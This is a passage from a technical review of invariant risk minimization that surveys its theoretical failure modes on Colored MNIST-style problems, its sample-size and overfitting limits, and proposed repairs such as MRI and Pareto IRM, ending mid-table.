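The experiments by Lu and colleagues offer limited support for the method. In one, the label equals X₁, and X₂ is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 at test. A random neural network scrambles both variables into ten inputs. The mean squared errors at test were 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for the new method. But the label has a variance of 1, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1. When the scrambling was linear, ERM and IRM made almost no error, while the new method's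 error was about 1, no better than always predicting zero.

The ERM and IRM results fit the prediction that IRM behaves like ERM far from the training data. However, their errors varied so much between runs, with standard deviations of 230 and 105, that the gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference. Ordinary difficulty with extreme inputs could explain both methods' errors.

### What trained networks do

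Xu and Jaakkola came closer to testing the theorem on trained networks in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021). They proposed a measure called transfer risk, which is the loss of one training environment's best classifier, built on the learned features, in whichever other training environment it does worst. They proved that a predictor built like the one in Theorem 6.1 can have a near-optimal IRMv1 loss and a high transfer risk, because the best classifiers for its features differ between environments.

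They then trained networks on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST and on the PACS pictures. Accuracy in new environments was:

| Training method | Ten-class Colored MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57% | 74% |
| IRMv1 | 57% | 73% |
| Minimizing transfer risk | 78% | 81% |

The IRMv1 networks reached a small IRMv1 loss but did no better than ERM, so a small loss is poor evidence that a network has learned the invariant rule. But these accuracies don't show that the networks had learned anything like the ball construction, because a network that relied on colour everywhere could score the same. The networks trained on transfer risk also had a slightly lower IRMv1 loss than those trained on IRMv1, so IRMv1 training had missed solutions that were better even by its own measure.

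A bad predictor can also pass the penalty without an unusual representation if the training environments are very similar. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in this case, a representation based on environmental features can have a small penalty in every training environment and a large one at test. In Colored MNIST, if colour agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty on the colour rule would be 25 times smaller, and the λ needed to make the digit rule preferable would rise from about 19 to about 460.

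IRMv1's results also depend on where training starts. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), a network trained from scratch with a heavy IRMv1 penalty learns no features, even with more environments. After enough ordinary training, the same penalty strengthens the invariant features and suppresses the environmental ones. This agrees with the original Colored MNIST experiment, where the first 190 steps were close to ordinary training. IRMv1 therefore depends on ERM to find the invariant features first.

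In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) studied how much of an environmental feature remains as λ grows, using a small model in which each feature's influence is the product of two weights. When both weights are close to zero, IRM's penalty depends on their fourth power, so it is too flat to push them all the way to zero. With the simplest penalty of this kind, the remaining influence is a constant divided by (m + λγ), where m reflects the curvature of the ordinary loss and γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. Increasing λ tenfold therefore reduces the influence by at most a factor of ten and never removes it.

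IRM's penalty has further terms that make the effect of raising λ less regular, and in the experiments the environmental feature's influence did not always fall as λ rose. Small neural networks trained with penalties of this type showed broadly the same pattern, in which the influence shrank gradually but did not disappear, although the behaviour at large λ varied with the network. The failure in these experiments is more ordinary than the one in Theorem 6.1, because the predictor relies less on the environmental feature but still uses it.

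## January 2021: the practical objective is not the ideal one

The failures described in October 2020 occur only with too few environments or in regions that the training data barely reach. In January 2021, Kamath and colleagues described a failure that occurs without either condition. Their problem has two inputs, each with two possible values. Every combination occurs in training, and the data are unlimited. Adding environments may not help, because the failure comes from replacing IRM's two-level objective with IRMv1.

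Ideal IRM lets the classifier be any function of the features, while the linear form only lets it multiply them by constants. Both require the classifier to be exactly optimal in every environment. IRMv1 replaces this requirement with a penalty of weight λ, and approaches the linear form as λ grows.

### Colored MNIST in two bits

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit bit X₁ equals Y except with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The colour bit X₂ equals Y except with probability β, which varies between environments. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 at test. The loss is half the squared error, so always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5.

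The linear form works with these values. The table gives each predictor's output when the digit bit is +1. Reversing both bits reverses the output's sign.

| Predictor | Colour +1 | Colour −1 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.985 |
| Ideal IRM and the linear form | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The sign of ERM's output follows the colour, so it is wrong on 90% of test examples. Both versions of IRM ignore colour and have the same loss in every environment.

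Kamath and colleagues then set α to 0.1 and trained on β = 0.2 and 0.25. The digit is now the better clue in both training environments, which should make the problem easier.

| Predictor | Colour +1 | Colour −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
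| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear form relies on colour more than ordinary training (ERM) does. When both rules are written as weighted sums of the two bits, colour has a weight of 0.33 in the linear form and 0.25 in ERM. Raising λ moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ERM rule towards the linear form's rule, so a stronger penalty increases the reliance on colour.

However, the damage is to confidence, not accuracy. ERM and both versions of IRM predict the label that matches the digit, so all three are right 90% of the time, even at test. With the linear form, confidence is far too high when a misleading colour agrees with a misleading digit, and too low when the colour disagrees with a correct digit. That matters to a doctor who acts on a predicted probability, but a benchmark that measures only accuracy would not detect it.

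### How a rule that uses colour passes the test

For squared error, ideal IRM requires the average label at each output value to be the same in every environment. The linear form requires only one equation per environment for a predictor f:

E[(f(X) − Y) · f(X)] = 0.

Errors at different output values can therefore cancel. The next table compares the linear form's output with the true average label, again for a digit bit of +1.

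| Colour bit | Output | True average at β = 0.2 | True average at β = 0.25 | True average at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

The output is too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. Weighted by output and frequency, the two errors contribute +0.007 and −0.007 in the first training environment, and +0.018 and −0.018 in the second, so they cancel in both. They also cancel in the test environment, at +0.164 and −0.164, so the IRMv1 penalty would be zero even if it were computed on the test data.

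Ideal IRM excludes the rule because no single classifier is optimal in both training environments. When the bits disagree, the best prediction is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

### Why infinitely many environments may not help

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied a short derivation that shows exactly when this happens. The rules in question have the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which measure how strongly each bit is correlated with the label. The linear condition becomes

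w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another gives 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is that w₂ = 0, in which case w₁ is 0 or a. These are the zero rule and the ideal rule. The other possibility is

w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

Neither formula contains b, so these two rules satisfy the condition for every value of β. Each environment's condition describes an ellipse in the plane of w₁ and w₂. In the linear example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3), a third environment excluded the misleading rule because its circle missed the point where the other two circles crossed. Here, all the ellipses pass through the same four points, so adding environments cannot exclude either rule.

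The extra rules exist only when a² exceeds 1/2, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. A more reliable invariant feature therefore makes the linear form less safe. Colored MNIST uses α = 0.25, which lies between these values, so the original demonstration could not have revealed the problem. With the logistic loss, the failure occurs when α is below about 0.077. In the formulas, w₁ is larger in size than w₂ whenever there is any label noise, so in this two-bit problem the extra rules never change which label the predictor favours.

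When several rules satisfy the condition, the linear form picks the one with the lowest average training loss. For α = 0.1, it picks the rule with positive weight on colour whenever the average β is below about 0.29. The choice therefore depends on how much the environments weaken the misleading clue on average, not on how many there are. A million environments with β between 0 and 0.28 would not change it. Adding a single environment would change it if colour matched the label there less than about 58% of the time, because the average of the three β values would then rise above 0.29.

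### The same failure in neural networks

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST images, using squared error and 100 random settings for each method. They reported the whole spread of results because the original comparison had favoured IRMv1. In that comparison, Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy on the test set and ERM's arbitrarily.

On the original problem, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM at test. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, the two had about the same test loss, and choosing the network with the lowest training objective gave a loss close to that of always predicting 0. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM here. This was easier to see when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, and clearest when their roles were also swapped, so that colour was the invariant feature. The effect was generally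 weaker with the logistic loss. With real networks, IRMv1 therefore loses its advantage on this problem, but does not always do as badly as the theory predicts.

### Invariant rules can have different losses

Ideal IRM also has a weakness: it requires the average label for each feature value to be the same in every environment, but doesn't constrain how often each value occurs. For example, a symptom may indicate the same probability of disease at every hospital but be rare at some. A rule based on that symptom is invariant, but of little use where few patients have it.

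Kamath and colleagues built an example with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone, and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, in every environment. The distribution of X₁ is fixed, but X₂ equals 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. The features also interact in a way that depends on θ, so no invariant rule can use both. The two candidates have these losses:

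- 0.3X₁ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere.
- 0.3X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ.

If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks 0.3X₂. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and its loss rises to 0.5, no better than predicting 0 every time. IRM therefore picks the rule with the higher worst-case loss, even though it has identified every invariance correctly.

A stricter condition would require the joint distribution of label and features to be the same in every environment. That would exclude X₂, but no representation could satisfy it if label frequencies differed between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about future environments.

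### When a few environments are enough

Both failures so far occur even though the training environments identify exactly the rules that pass in all environments. Kamath and colleagues also asked when training environments are guaranteed to do this. If a parameter such as β determines each environment, it is not enough for the distribution to change continuously with that parameter. In their counterexample, the digit's reliability stays fixed over the first quarter of the parameter's range while the colour's changes. After that, the colour's reliability stays fixed and the digit's changes. Someone could train on all of the infinitely many environments in the first quarter and still wrongly conclude that the digit was invariant.

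The guarantee requires the probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameter, which means that their values on any small interval determine their values everywhere. If the inputs and labels also take finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for ideal IRM. For the linear form, the general proof requires a continuous range of training environments, although two are enough in the two-bit case. With continuous inputs, the proof requires such a range for ideal IRM too, and the example with means (3, 1) and (1, 3) shows that two environments can be too few.

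Analyticity is a strong assumption. It might suit a physical quantity such as temperature, but a hospital's data changes abruptly when the hospital buys a new scanner.

### Exact invariance disappears in finite samples

All these results assume that the distributions are known. In a finite sample, every correlation differs slightly from its true value, so rules that are truly invariant are no longer exactly invariant in the data. Very likely, no rule then satisfies ideal IRM's constraint. Even a constant prediction fails, because the average label differs slightly from sample to sample. The zero rule always satisfies the linear form's constraint, but there may be no better rule that does.

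To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and shifted the values slightly, for example from (0.25, 0.1) to (0.245, 0.105). With 7,500 examples, an estimate of a 25% rate is typically off by about 0.005. The linear form finds the digit rule on the exact values but always predicts 0 on the shifted ones. Extra environments can make this worse, because two ellipses that cross will still cross after a small shift, while three that meet at a point away from the origin will rarely still do so.

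IRMv1 is more forgiving because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. At small λ, it behaved much the same on the exact and shifted values, but beyond a certain λ it collapsed to predicting 0 on the shifted ones. A user therefore needs a λ large enough to discourage the use of colour and small enough to tolerate sampling noise, and should raise it only as the dataset grows. *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) similarly found that small changes to the best regression rule can make IRMv1 unstable, and sometimes worse than ERM in new environments.

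An approximate version of ideal IRM might accept any classifier within a small margin of the best in each environment. Kamath and colleagues suggested this but did not know how to implement it. Sample-complexity results instead cover an approximate version of the linear form.

### The 2022 diagnosis

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) traced the gap between the two versions to IRM comparing environments only indirectly. For squared error, ideal IRM requires that, in each environment, the average label among examples with output o equals o. Environments agree with one another only because they share the target o. The linear form requires only that the average of output times label equals the average squared output. The average squared output can differ between environments, so meeting this requirement doesn't make them agree. For the misleading rule in the two-bit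 example, both averages are 0.70 in the first training environment, 0.67 in the second and 0.24 at test.

Huh and Baidya call this a "fundamental design flaw" and argue that IRM guarantees no meaningful invariance under any restricted family of classifiers, but that claim is too strong. In the two-bit example, letting the classifier add a multiple of the cubed output is enough to rule out the misleading rule. The errors must then cancel under two different weightings, which is possible only if both errors are zero, and the misleading rule doesn't meet this condition. A slightly richer family of classifiers can therefore make the practical objective match the ideal one, at least when the output takes few values.

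Their alternative, MRI, reverses the direction of the condition. It requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of output times label be the same. In the two-bit problem, this means

a·w₁ + b₁·w₂ = a·w₁ + b₂·w₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are the values of b in the two training environments. Since they differ, w₂ must be 0. The remaining problem has a single best solution, the digit rule, and no false valleys in which training could get stuck.

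Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all environmental features if there are more environments than environmental features and these features' average products with the label are in general position. MRI-v1 therefore needs about as many environments as IRM does in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but the theorem does not require binary labels or normally distributed features. MRI-v1 also excludes the 4-and-2 blend that IRM accepts when variances differ, because the blend's average product with the label is 10 in one environment and 12 in the other.

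The drawback is a stronger assumption, that the distributions of the label and of the invariant features stay the same across environments. Example 1 from the IRM paper violates this, since the variance of X₁ doubles. There, the average of X₁Y is σ² and the average of X₂Y is 2σ², so a rule satisfies MRI-v1 in both environments only if w₁ = −2w₂. The output of such a rule is uncorrelated with Y, so the best rule MRI-v1 allows is to always predict 0. The linear form of IRM solves the same example with two environments.

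Huh and Baidya tested both methods on image problems that meet their assumptions. Each image in the Shape-Texture task combines a coarse wave pattern with a fine one. The direction of the coarse pattern is related to the label in the same way in every environment. The fine pattern predicts the label better in training but is useless at test. The table gives test risk, with accuracy in brackets. The oracle is ERM trained on data where the misleading feature is uncorrelated with the label.

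| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | MRI-v1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-Texture, regression | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Shape-Texture, classification | 1.16 (50%) | 0.51 (77%) | 0.47 (86%) | 0.47 (86%) |
| Colored MNIST, original | 1.44 (10%) | 0.69 (66%) | 0.64 (65%) | 0.58 (74%) |
| Colored MNIST, less label noise | 0.73 (80%) | 0.47 (91%) | 0.29 (90%) | 0.24 (94%) |

On Colored MNIST, MRI-v1 improves the risk but not the accuracy, which fits the two-bit analysis. The scores also depend on how the researchers enforced the conditions. The table shows results for the augmented Lagrangian method, which keeps a running correction for violations and so needs only a moderate penalty weight. With an ordinary penalty of weight 10,000, IRMv1 often collapsed to a constant output, and its accuracy on the less noisy Colored MNIST was 52%, compared with 91% under the augmented Lagrangian method.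 Much of IRMv1's poor record on such problems may come from the optimization method rather than the objective.

MRI-v1 was less accurate than ERM on two-class versions of two photograph datasets, scoring 71% against 75% on VLCS and 36% against 39% on Terra Incognita. Huh and Baidya suspect that the environments in these datasets overlap too little for either IRM or MRI to work.

### Other ways to close the gap

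Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, work directly with the ideal condition. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability have the label. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant in the ideal sense, and that any invariant classifier becomes calibrated after a simple adjustment of its outputs. The misleading two-bit rule fails because it is miscalibrated in both training environments, and their method finds the invariant classifier there. For linear classifiers on normally distributed features, their guarantee requires more than twice as many environments as environmental features.

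Another repair adds a penalty on the variance of risk between environments. The misleading rule's training losses are 0.151 and 0.167, while the digit rule's are both 0.18. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that requiring equal risks as well as the linear condition recovers exactly the ideal invariant rules in two-bit problems. On the failing version of Colored MNIST, test accuracy was:

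| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 76.8% |
| Risk-variance penalty alone | 82.9% |
| Both penalties, with automatically adjusted weights | 83.7% |
| Oracle | 86.5% |

The variance penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain. On six WILDS datasets, the combined method beat ERM on four, while IRMv1 did worse than ERM on five. But the penalty also adds an assumption, that risk is equal across environments. In Example 1, the correct rule has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the penalty would count against it.

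The most direct repair would be to solve the ideal problem exactly, but *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows why that is unlikely to work in general. Even with two environments whose covariances are known exactly, deciding whether any set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The problem remains hard even when the data identify the correct rule. This is a worst-case result about selecting variables, not about learning features from images, but it suggests that invariant causal prediction uses exhaustive search at least partly because the problem is hard. Grunenwald and colleagues note that people still typically use IRMv1 in practice.

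## 2020 to 2022: limited data and networks that fit every example

Most of the failures described so far would occur even with unlimited data from each environment, but limited data cause two more. First, IRM may need a large sample before it outperforms ERM, and on some kinds of data it never does. Second, a network large enough to fit every training example can bring the IRM penalty close to zero regardless of which features it uses.

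### When ordinary training is enough

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares how many examples IRM and ERM each need to get close to the best rule for unseen environments. These numbers depend on how the data are generated.

Under covariate shift, the average label for any given input is the same in every environment, and environments differ only in how common each input is. Photographs labelled by people roughly fit this description. The full input is then already an invariant representation, so IRM has nothing to remove. If the model can express the correct rule and every environment can produce every input, ERM with enough data learns the correct average label for every input, and no other rule does better in a new environment.

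An environmental feature can carry extra information about the label, either because the label produces the feature or because a hidden cause affects both. In these cases, ERM uses the feature no matter how much data it has, but IRM can find the right rule if there are enough environments.

### How many examples each method needs

In a finite sample, often no useful rule satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, so Ahuja and colleagues allow the penalty to be as large as some small number ε. They also assume that the learner chooses from a finite list of H candidate rules. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability 1 − δ, it is enough for ERM to have

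(8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ) examples,

where L is the largest possible loss. Under covariate shift, the number for IRM is the larger of

(8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ),

where L′ is the largest possible size of the derivative in IRM's penalty. The second expression does not depend on H, so for a long enough list only the first matters. With a million candidates and δ = 1%, the first is less than 4% above the number for ERM. IRM therefore costs little under covariate shift, but it gains nothing either.

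For the other kinds of shift, the analysis uses the linear model from Theorem 9 of the IRM paper. There IRM needs (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ) examples, and the distance between its coefficients and the correct ones is at most proportional to √ε. Halving that distance means cutting ε to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many examples. (The formal statement goes further and makes the learned coefficients an exact multiple of the correct ones. That can't hold in general, because any slack in the constraint also admits rules that put a tiny weight on an environmental feature, and such rules can have lower risk.)

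The number of examples required also grows with the square of the number of inputs, d. The calculation assumes 2d environments. If the label is a polynomial of degree p in the invariant features, the required number of environments grows like dᵖ and the required number of examples like d²ᵖ. For a quadratic rule, doubling the inputs would take about four times as many environments and 16 times as many examples.

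### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions by colouring the digits in four ways:

- Covariate shift: no labels flip. The researchers select examples so that colour usually matches the digit's class.
- Label produces colour: the original Colored MNIST.
- Hidden common cause: colour records, with some errors, whether the label flipped. Colour alone then carries almost no information about the label, but a network that reads both digit and colour can undo many of the flips.
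- Hybrid: colour follows the label 80% of the time and the flip 20% of the time.

In each version, the colour signal is right 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test. The table gives test error in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Version | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples | Best invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3 / 42.8 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 | 0 |
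| Label produces colour | 78.0 / 77.1 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 25 |
| Hidden common cause | 65.2 / 65.6 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 25 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 / 67.0 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 59.7 / 32.8 | 25 |

Under covariate shift, each method is sometimes ahead and neither is clearly better. In the other versions, IRM has little or no advantage at 1,000 examples, leads by less than two points at 5,000, and leads by 23 to 39 points at 60,000. But even with 60,000 examples, its error is close to the 50% of random guessing when there is a hidden common cause.

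The comparison slightly favors IRM. The researchers chose λ by training-domain validation, which had failed on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, but the smallest value they tried was 10,000, so the search could not select a penalty weak enough to approximate ERM. They also trained ERM for 100 passes over the data and IRM for only 1,000 steps, which gave ERM more time to memorize flipped labels.

In a regression experiment with ten inputs, more data reduced IRM's error only up to a point. When the label produced the environmental features, IRM's error in the coefficients fell from 0.82 with 50 examples to 0.53 with 1,000, then stayed there up to 2,000, where ERM's error was 0.77. The plateau could be due to using only two training environments, when the theory calls for 20, or to limiting λ to at most 0.1.

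### Environments must overlap

If no feature value occurs in more than one environment, IRM has nothing to compare. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of bird photographs and bird sketches, which even an ideal representation might place in separate regions. IRM would then have no advantage over ERM. They suggest this as one reason for IRM's poor results in DomainBed, and another is that many of the datasets there are probably close to covariate shift.

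They also suggest training a separate ERM model in each environment as an informal check. If the environments overlap strongly and the models still disagree a lot, the models probably rely on environmental features, and IRM may help. They offer this as an initial thought and do not test it. The check would be easy to try before using IRM.

### Classifiers that fit every example

Many modern networks have more parameters than training examples and can interpolate, meaning they fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. Interpolation often does no harm on new data from the same distribution, and is then called "benign overfitting". Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation can make invariance impossible to learn.

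Their label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers:

x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise with variance σ² in every direction.

The vector μ_c is the invariant signal, and μ_s, at right angles to it, is the environmental signal. Only θ, a number between −1 and 1, differs between environments. The learner receives N₁ examples with θ = 1 and N₂ examples with another value, θ₂, and d is much larger than the total N. The learner must choose a linear classifier w, which predicts the sign of w·x. The classifier's score is its worst error rate over all allowed values of θ.

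The theorem concerns classifiers that fit the training data with some room to spare. A classifier has margin γ if y(w·x)/‖w‖ exceeds γσ√d for every training example, where σ√d is roughly the length of an input. Take any sample sizes above 65 and any γ up to 1/(4√N). Then for suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, each of the following holds with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-phase method finds a classifier whose worst error is below any target set in advance.
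2. The plain average of y·x over the training data fits every example with a margin above 1/(4√N).
3. Any classifier that a method learns from the data, and that fits every example with margin γ, has a worst error of at least 50%.

Some classifiers are invariant and also fit every example. In this setting, w = μ_c is one. But many other classifiers fit the data equally well, and no method can reliably identify an invariant one from the examples.

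The theorem requires θ₂, for the second environment, to be above −N₁γ/√(288N₂). With N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and the largest permitted γ, that bound is about −0.04. The theorem therefore covers cases where the environmental signal is weaker or useless in the second environment. If the signal clearly reverses there, the theorem applies only when the first environment has vastly more data.

### Why fitting everything prevents invariance

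The proof has four steps.

1. A classifier's error in an environment depends on w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s). If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the environmental signal cancels or outweighs the invariant one at θ = −1, and the error there is at least 50%.
2. The learner knows μ_c and μ_s only through the examples. In a space with enough dimensions, any part of w that is not a combination of the examples is almost certainly at right angles to both signals. It therefore barely affects predictions, and w can be treated as a weighted sum of the vectors y·x.
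3. The noise in different examples also points in nearly perpendicular directions, and the shared signals are weak by comparison. An example therefore gets its margin almost entirely from its own weight in the sum. Fitting every example requires substantial positive weight throughout both environments.
4. Let B₁ and B₂ be the total weights on the two environments. Apart from noise, w·μ_s is proportional to B₁ + θ₂B₂. An invariant classifier needs this to be zero, which is impossible with positive weights unless θ₂ is negative. If μ_s is sufficiently stronger than μ_c, w then meets the condition in step 1.

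Suppose the two environments have 800 and 100 examples, θ₂ is 0, μ_s is twice as long as μ_c, and all the weights are equal. Then w·μ_s is 4 × 800/900 ≈ 3.6 times w·μ_c. The classifier does no better than chance at θ ≈ −0.28, and worse than chance below that. An invariant classifier would have to give the 800 examples a total weight of zero, and would then misclassify some of them.

The argument holds only when the environmental signal is strong, and the proof covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues argue, though, that a method that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in harder ones.

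### Why IRMv1 favours large margins

With the logistic loss, IRMv1's penalty encourages fitting every example, so it doesn't let IRMv1 escape the theorem. Let s be y times the network's output, so that s is positive when the prediction is right. The derivative that the penalty squares is the average of −s/(1 + eˢ) over an environment's examples. If every example has s = 5, the squared derivative is about 0.001. At s = 10 it is about 0.0000002. Once a classifier fits everything, doubling its weights brings both the loss and the penalty closer to zero, whichever features it uses.

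The examples with the smallest s contribute the most to the penalty, so among classifiers with weights of a given large size, the one with the largest margin has the lowest penalty. Wald and colleagues prove that with a small regularization term on the size of the weights, IRMv1's best solution approaches the maximum-margin classifier for the pooled data as that term shrinks to zero. ERM approaches the same classifier under the same conditions, and that classifier doesn't use the environment labels. The proof applies to the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach, but IRMv1 came very close to it in simulations.

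On Colored MNIST, for example, a large network that memorized every flipped label with high confidence would have almost no IRM penalty, even if it relied on colour for everything else.

The simulations compared ERM with IRMv1 and four other invariance methods, using 800 examples with θ = 1 and 100 with θ = 0, over 15 random draws. In low dimensions, the invariance methods had clearly better worst-case accuracy than ERM. Above roughly 100 dimensions, they began to fit all the training data, and their advantage shrank as the dimension grew, until IRMv1 was essentially identical to ERM.

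### Learning on one half, imposing invariance on the other

The two-phase method in the theorem keeps the invariance constraint away from data that the classifier has already fitted:

1. Split the examples from each environment into two halves.
2. On the first halves, average y·x separately in each environment. This gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂, which may fit their own data perfectly.
3. On the second halves, choose two numbers v₁ and v₂ and combine the classifiers as v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. Maximize the average of y times the output, on the condition that examples with label +1 have the same average output in both environments.

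The two adjustable numbers, v₁ and v₂, cannot fit hundreds of fresh examples, so the condition now constrains them. Suppose θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. Apart from noise, w₁ is μ_c + μ_s and w₂ is μ_c + ½μ_s. The condition then gives v₁ = −½ and v₂ = 1, so the combination is ½μ_c, which contains no environmental signal. If the second θ were 0.9, the same subtraction would leave only a tenth of μ_c, so the method needs much more data when the environments are similar. Two environments can be enough because there is only one environmental direction to cancel.

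In the simulations, a version of this method did not fit all the training data and became robust as the dimension grew. Wald and colleagues also tried it on the Waterbirds images, replacing IRM's penalty with a fairness penalty meant to equalize the share of waterbirds missed on land and water backgrounds. They expanded features from a pretrained network into between 50 and 2,500 random features and trained a linear classifier on them. Ordinary joint training with the penalty narrowed the gap until about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every training image. Beyond that, the penalty had no effect. Training in two phases with the penalty narrowed the gap by about 20% on average at every size.

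This result is a problem for Sener and Koltun's proposal to minimize a penalty only among models with the lowest training risk. They note that a large network has many such models, probably some invariant and some not. In the setting of *Malign Overfitting*, μ_c does well everywhere, as their method requires, yet no method can find a good classifier among those that fit the data. The gains that Sener and Koltun report on WILDS suggest that real data are often easier than this setting.

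### A penalty both too strong and too weak

Even with plenty of data, someone has to choose λ and decide when to apply it. In Colored MNIST, the objective favours the colour rule when λ is below about 19. A very large λ creates a different problem at the start of training, when the network's outputs are near zero.

While outputs are small, the logistic loss falls by about m/2 as m, the average of y times the output, grows, and the squared derivative rises to about m²/4. The total change, −m/2 + λm²/4, is lowest at m = 1/λ, so with λ = 10,000 training tends to stall at m = 0.0001. The digit rule is a better solution further away, but the squared derivative peaks at about 0.004 on the direct route to it. With the λ of roughly 91,000 from the original experiment, the penalty would peak at about 370 along that route, while reaching the digit rule would lower the loss by only 0.13. This is why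 Arjovsky and colleagues needed the 190 steps of nearly ordinary training before the full penalty took effect.

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) tested nine methods, including IRMv1, on Colored MNIST. They tried five penalty weights for each method, with 0 to 250 epochs of ordinary training beforehand. Without ordinary training, all nine methods failed at every weight. With it, results varied erratically with the number of epochs, and too many epochs could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. They chose the weight and the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, so a real user would do worse.

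Zhang and colleagues then tried the opposite test. They started six methods from a network trained on images without colour, which was already close to the best solution, and applied the largest penalty weight. Test accuracy still fell as training went on. Penalties that were too strong for a network to learn under from scratch were still too weak to keep a good network where it was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may satisfy the penalties, as in the two-bit problem, or that the incentive to use colour, which is more predictive, may outweigh the penalties.

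Chen and colleagues show that a fixed λ can also rule out useful compromises between loss and penalty. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.42 and a penalty of 0.0075, another has 0.56 and 0, and a compromise has 0.50 and 0.004. When the penalty is multiplied by λ and added to the loss, the first network has the lowest total for small λ and the second for large λ, but the compromise never does. Their Pareto method, which combines IRMv1 with a penalty on the variance of risk, therefore begins with ordinary training and then adjusts the penalty weights at every step. On the original Colored MNIST it reached about 69% accuracy, compared with 66% for the same penalties at fixed weights.

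They also used the penalties to choose among trained models. For IRMv1, this raised accuracy in the reversed Colored MNIST environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, which is still far below chance. On Terra Incognita, it raised accuracy at the worst camera site from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowered the average over the four sites by nearly four points.

Batch size, the number of examples used in each training step, also affects how well IRM works. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reports that large batches make IRM training unstable. Small batches worked better for every variant of IRM tested, even when the large-batch runs used techniques designed to make large batches work in ordinary training.

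### Better features before the penalty

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* also analyses which features ordinary training (ERM) learns, using a small two-layer network. ERM learns the invariant and environmental features at the same time, and learns the environmental feature faster if that feature predicts the label better. The invariant feature is therefore usually present even in a model that fails on new data, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer on unbiased data can work so well. But IRMv1 adds few features, so a feature that ERM has barely learned remains weak after IRMv1 training.

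Zhang and colleagues respond by building a wider set of features first. They train one network normally and sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. They then train a second network to do well on both groups, which forces it to use different features. Finally they train a single network to reproduce the outputs of both, and apply IRMv1 or ERM to its features. Test accuracy on Colored MNIST was:

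| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
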